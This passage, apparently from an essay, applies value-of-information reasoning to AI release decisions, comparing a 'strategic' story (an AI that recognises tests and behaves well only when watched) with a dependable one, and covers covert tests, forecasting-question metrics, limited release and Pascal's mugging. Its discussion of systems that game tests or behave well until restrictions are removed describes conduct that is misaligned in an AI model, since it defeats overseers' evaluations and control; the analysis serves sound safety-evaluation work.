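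AI increasingly suggests what scientists should investigate. *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters* (Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris, 2025) defines an idea's pursuit-worthiness as the expected value of what we would learn minus the expected practical cost. AI tools can improve this balance by suggesting plausible ideas or making research cheaper. But they can also create "illusions of pursuitworthiness", in which an idea looks more worth pursuing than it is. For example, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, sometimes predicts a stable shape for a protein region that has none, and biologists may then run pointless experiments. The paper also cites evidence that research ideas from language models seemed less fruitful than experts' ideas, even when expert researchers carried them out.

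Low costs can also tempt people to pursue useless ideas. If a tool makes ninety-nine mediocre ideas almost free to pursue and leaves the best idea expensive, pursuing the ninety-nine may be sensible, because together they may teach us more for the same money. But with automated safety testing, a developer can spend a night running another thousand tests that the AI can recognise as tests. The long list of passes will look like progress, although it doesn't help show which story is true.

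### What a test is worth to a decision

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning the result of a test before deciding. Suppose a developer gives the strategic story a probability of 10 per cent and the dependable story 90. Releasing a strategic system would cause 100 units of harm, and releasing a dependable one would cause none. Delaying the release would prevent that harm but cause a loss of 5 units in either case. Without a test, releasing has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100, or 10 units, so the developer should delay and accept the loss of 5.

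If strategic and dependable systems are equally likely to pass a test, the result leaves the probability at 10 per cent and the developer delays anyway. The test has a value of 0, however many times the developer repeats it. But suppose 90 per cent of strategic systems would fail a covert test, compared with only 5 per cent of dependable ones.

| Result | Chance of this result | Chance that the system is strategic | Expected cost of releasing | Better choice |
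|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 13.5% | 67% | 67 | Delay, at a cost of 5 |
| Pass | 86.5% | 1.2% | 1.2 | Release |

With the test, the expected cost is 0.135 × 5 + 0.865 × 1.16, or about 1.7. Without it, the expected cost is 5, so the test is worth about 3.3. A perfect test would be worth only 4.5, because the developer would still have to delay if the system turned out to be strategic.

The developer need not think the strategic story likely for the same test to be worth running.

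| Chance of the strategic story | Best choice without the test | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with it | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Release | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1% | Release | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 5% | Either | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 10% | Delay | 5.0 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 50% | Delay | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |

If the probability that the system is strategic starts at 1 per cent, a failed test raises it to only about 15 per cent. The system is still probably dependable, but releasing it would now have an expected loss of 15, so the developer should delay. A threat can therefore be worth testing for, and even worth taking precautions against after a failed test, when it is probably not real.

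The test is most useful if the developer initially puts the chance that the system is strategic at 5 per cent, where the choice between releasing and delaying is closest. At 0.1 per cent, the developer would release the system even if it failed. At 50 per cent, the developer would delay even if it passed, because the chance that it was strategic would still be 9.5 per cent.

A test can be informative and still have no value, because its result may not change the decision. If only half of strategic systems would fail the covert test, a pass would lower the developer's probability that the system is strategic from 10 per cent to about 5.5. Releasing would then have an expected loss of 5.5, still more than that of delaying, so the developer would delay whatever the result. In this example, the test has value only if more than 55 per cent of strategic systems would fail it, which is another reason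 to find out beforehand whether the system can recognise the test.

King objects to formal models of pursuit because people mostly want to know where the numbers come from, and they can't learn that from the models. The objection applies to these figures too, since nobody knows what proportion of strategic systems would fail a particular test. Still, the developer can try a range of numbers and see whether the decision changes. If it doesn't, there is no need to argue about the exact figure.

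### Comparing two stories in practice

We can start by writing down what each story predicts in the same list of situations, with rough probabilities. The dependable and strategic stories will give the same predictions for most of the list, so we can ignore those situations and concentrate on the ones where the predictions differ, such as real work or a test that looks exactly like it.

If we can't observe any of those situations, we can look for an earlier step in one story's mechanism. The strategic story requires a system to be able to recognise tests, to consider without being asked whether it is in one, and to behave differently as a result, and researchers can study each of these steps. Finding that a system can recognise tests supports the story only slightly, but finding that it can't would count heavily against the story.

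Before anyone sees a result, both sides should agree on what would count for or against them and by roughly how much. Someone who has agreed that the system is unlikely to detect a covert test can't easily claim after a pass that it must have detected the test, and a failure in a simulated office is hard to dismiss as play-acting for anyone who accepted the office as realistic. It also helps to decide in advance what an unclear result would mean, and to change only one thing at a time, as the researchers who rewrote the shutdown instructions mostly did.

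We can then rank the investigations by value minus cost. The table does this for the release decision, assuming a 10 per cent chance that the strategic story is true and using invented costs.

| Investigation | Strategic systems that fail | Dependable systems that fail | Value | Cost | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another thousand familiar tests | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| A quick covert test | 70% | 5% | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
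| A careful covert test | 90% | 5% | 3.3 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| A careful test and a study of the system's internal workings | 98% | 2% | 4.2 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

The investigation that takes the fewest resources is the worst choice here. The most informative one is not the best, because its extra accuracy does not justify the extra resources it takes.

A third story can change the ranking. Suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that the system is honest but has an ordinary fault that appears only in very long tasks, which leaves 80 per cent for the dependable story. Releasing a faulty system would cause a loss of 40. If faulty systems behave like dependable ones in the careful covert test, releasing the system after a pass would have an expected loss of about 5.5. The developer would therefore delay even after a pass, so the test would be worth 0.

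Suppose the developer could also run a long trial that 90 per cent of faulty systems and 5 per cent of all others would fail. That trial alone would also be worth 0, because a strategic system would probably pass it. A developer who valued each test separately would therefore reject both. But running both would be worth about 2.4, because a system that passed both would be safe enough to release. This figure assumes that the two results are independent for each kind of system.

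### Measuring how far an answer would change people's minds

Forecasters face a similar difficulty when they choose questions. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Conditional Trees* that a question with several conditions can be more informative than any of the conditions alone, and that we can't work out their combined effect by asking about each one separately.

McCaslin and colleagues, at the Forecasting Research Institute, use "value of information" to mean an expected change in belief, not an expected improvement in a decision. Let U be the event people ultimately care about, such as human extinction caused by AI, and let C be a positive answer to some earlier question. Their measure is:

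VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If a person's probability changes from *p* to *q*, it is:

D(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

A dramatic event scores poorly if it is very unlikely, and so does a likely event that would hardly change anyone's mind. McCaslin and colleagues also divide the score by the most the person could learn, which is what they would gain by finding out whether U happens. This makes it easier to compare people with very different starting points, because on the original scale almost any question would look useless to someone already nearly certain about U.

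Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a good question on this measure. A person might put the chance of a catastrophe at 25 per cent and the chance of a positive answer to the question at 20 per cent. A positive answer would lower their estimate of the chance of catastrophe to 6.2 per cent, and a negative one would raise it to 29.7 per cent. They would gain about 5 per cent as much from learning the answer as from learning whether the catastrophe happens.

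To find such questions, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 24 people, mostly specialists in AI or existential risk. They asked each person for events that were at least 10 per cent likely and would greatly change that person's estimate of the danger. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions, which eight experienced forecasters assessed. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. But only eight forecasters took part, and the websites had not been trying to find questions of this kind. The interviewers noticed that people tended to suggest dramatic, improbable events, though likelier, less dramatic ones might have been more useful.

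A question can score well on this measure without helping anyone decide what to do. The covert test that only half of strategic systems would fail gives about 20 per cent of the maximum information, but it did not help our developer decide. A government choosing between two policies should therefore also ask whether any answer would change its choice.

The institute's value of discrimination is the present disagreement between two people minus the disagreement they should expect after learning the answer to a question. The institute calculates both disagreements with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but percentage points are enough to show the idea.

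| | Worried forecaster | Sceptic | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger now | 20% | 1% | 19 |
| Chance of a positive answer | 60% | 5% | |
| Danger if the answer is positive | 30% | 10% | 20 |
| Danger if the answer is negative | 5% | 0.5% | 4.5 |

The two forecasters disagree about how likely a positive answer is, so the institute uses the geometric mean of their odds as a compromise, which gives about 22 per cent here. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 20 + 0.78 × 4.5, or about 7.9 points, so the question has a value of discrimination of about 11 points. A negative value would mean that the answer is expected to push the two further apart.

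Most of the expected narrowing of the gap comes from the two forecasters' disagreement about how likely a positive answer is. If both had given it the same probability, the expected gap would have stayed at exactly 19 percentage points, unless one of the answers made the sceptic more worried than the other forecaster.

Two people can agree and still be wrong. They may also divide the subject up so differently that a question important to one makes little sense to the other. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting*, a post on LessWrong, suggests using the other person's breakdown of the problem with one's own probabilities. If the results still differ, the two people at least know which probabilities to argue about.

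### Acting without a test

When nobody can run a useful test before a decision is due, it makes sense to look for an action that does reasonably well under both stories. Our developer might release the system to a few customers, keep it away from money and passwords, have people check its work, and be ready to withdraw it. Suppose this limited release would lead to a loss of 2 units if the system is dependable and 15 if it is strategic.

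| Action | Cost if dependable | Cost if strategic | Expected cost at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Delay | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Limited release | 2 | 15 | 3.3 |

A limited release is the best choice for anyone who puts the probability of the strategic story between about 2.3 and 23 per cent. Two people who put it at 3 and 20 per cent can therefore agree about what to do without settling their disagreement. One sceptic in the 2023 project on AI risk thought that even a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance, since both were far too high.

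The figure of 15 assumes that the restrictions work. A strategic system might behave well until the developer removed them, so months of good behaviour would not by themselves justify a full release. The figure for delay might also be too low if a less careful competitor would release something worse in the meantime. Advocates of caution and advocates of speed both have to include such side effects in their calculations, even those that don't help their case.

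People who distrust all these probabilities may prefer to compare only the worst outcomes. By that rule, delay is the best choice, because its worst loss is 5, compared with 15 and 100 for the other options. But delay would still be the best choice if the strategic story had only a one in a billion chance of being true, so anyone with a sufficiently frightening story could control the decision.

### Pascal's mugging

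Using expected costs doesn't completely remove this problem. In 2007, Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people unless he gets it. We are almost certain he is lying, but he can always name a larger number. If that number grows faster than our doubts, the harm multiplied by its probability will eventually outweigh the five dollars. Yudkowsky called this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that the possibility of an infinite reward makes it wise to believe in God.

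Critics suspect that the argument about AI works the same way. In the release decision, even a story with a one in a million chance of being true would favour delay if the predicted loss exceeded 5 million units. The objection applies equally to the argument that we must build AI quickly because a delay might deprive trillions of future people of good lives.

Those who worry about AI usually answer that the probability isn't tiny. Carlsmith put it above 10 per cent, and even the median sceptic's final estimate of 0.12 per cent is about 1 in 800. We wear seat belts on journeys with a far smaller chance of a fatal crash. Critics can reply that these estimates rest on the same disputed, unverifiable arguments, and that some sceptics gave much lower figures. But Ord and colleagues' formula shows that distrusting an argument doesn't automatically make the danger negligible.

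Other replies to the mugger are more general, but each has a drawback. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that our doubts should grow in proportion to the number of people at stake, because very few people can ever be in a position to decide the fate of so many. The mugger then gains nothing by naming a larger number. But a few people do reach such positions, as the physicists who built the first atomic bomb arguably did, so we can't make the doubt so strong that no evidence could overcome it.

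We could instead put an upper limit on how bad any outcome can be. Suppose our developer counts no loss as worse than 10,000 units. A story with a one in a million chance of being true then adds at most 0.01 to the expected loss from release, while a 0.12 per cent chance of losing 10,000 adds 12, which still favours delay. The limit lets the developer set aside remote fantasies without ignoring ordinary small risks. But above the limit, the developer has to treat a disaster and one a thousand times larger as equally bad.

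Another option is to ignore any risk whose probability is below some threshold. This is simple, but small risks accumulate over many releases, as they do over many years, so ignoring each one could mean accepting a large danger overall.

We can also look for an opposite story with equally large stakes. Perhaps paying the mugger will encourage a more powerful mugger, or a delayed AI system would have prevented some other catastrophe. This helps people who had considered only one side. But it doesn't justify ignoring both stories unless their probabilities are almost identical. When the stakes are large enough, even the difference between 1.0 and 1.1 in a million could determine the decision.

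Large stakes don't make a test valuable if its result can't help tell the stories apart. They can even make a fairly good test worthless. Suppose the strategic story has a one in a million chance of being true, but releasing the system would lose a billion units if it is. The expected loss from release is then 1,000. The careful covert test was worth 3.3 in the original example, but here a pass would still leave an expected loss of about 105. The developer would delay even after a pass, so the test would be worth 0.

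We should therefore ask anyone who relies on enormous stakes what result would let us stop taking the precaution. If they can name one and we have the resources to look for it, we can treat their story like any other hypothesis and compare the value of the test with the resources it requires. If no feasible result would be enough, the case for acting rests entirely on the probability and stakes they assign. Precautions that would also help under more likely stories are then much easier to justify than expensive ones that would help only under theirs.
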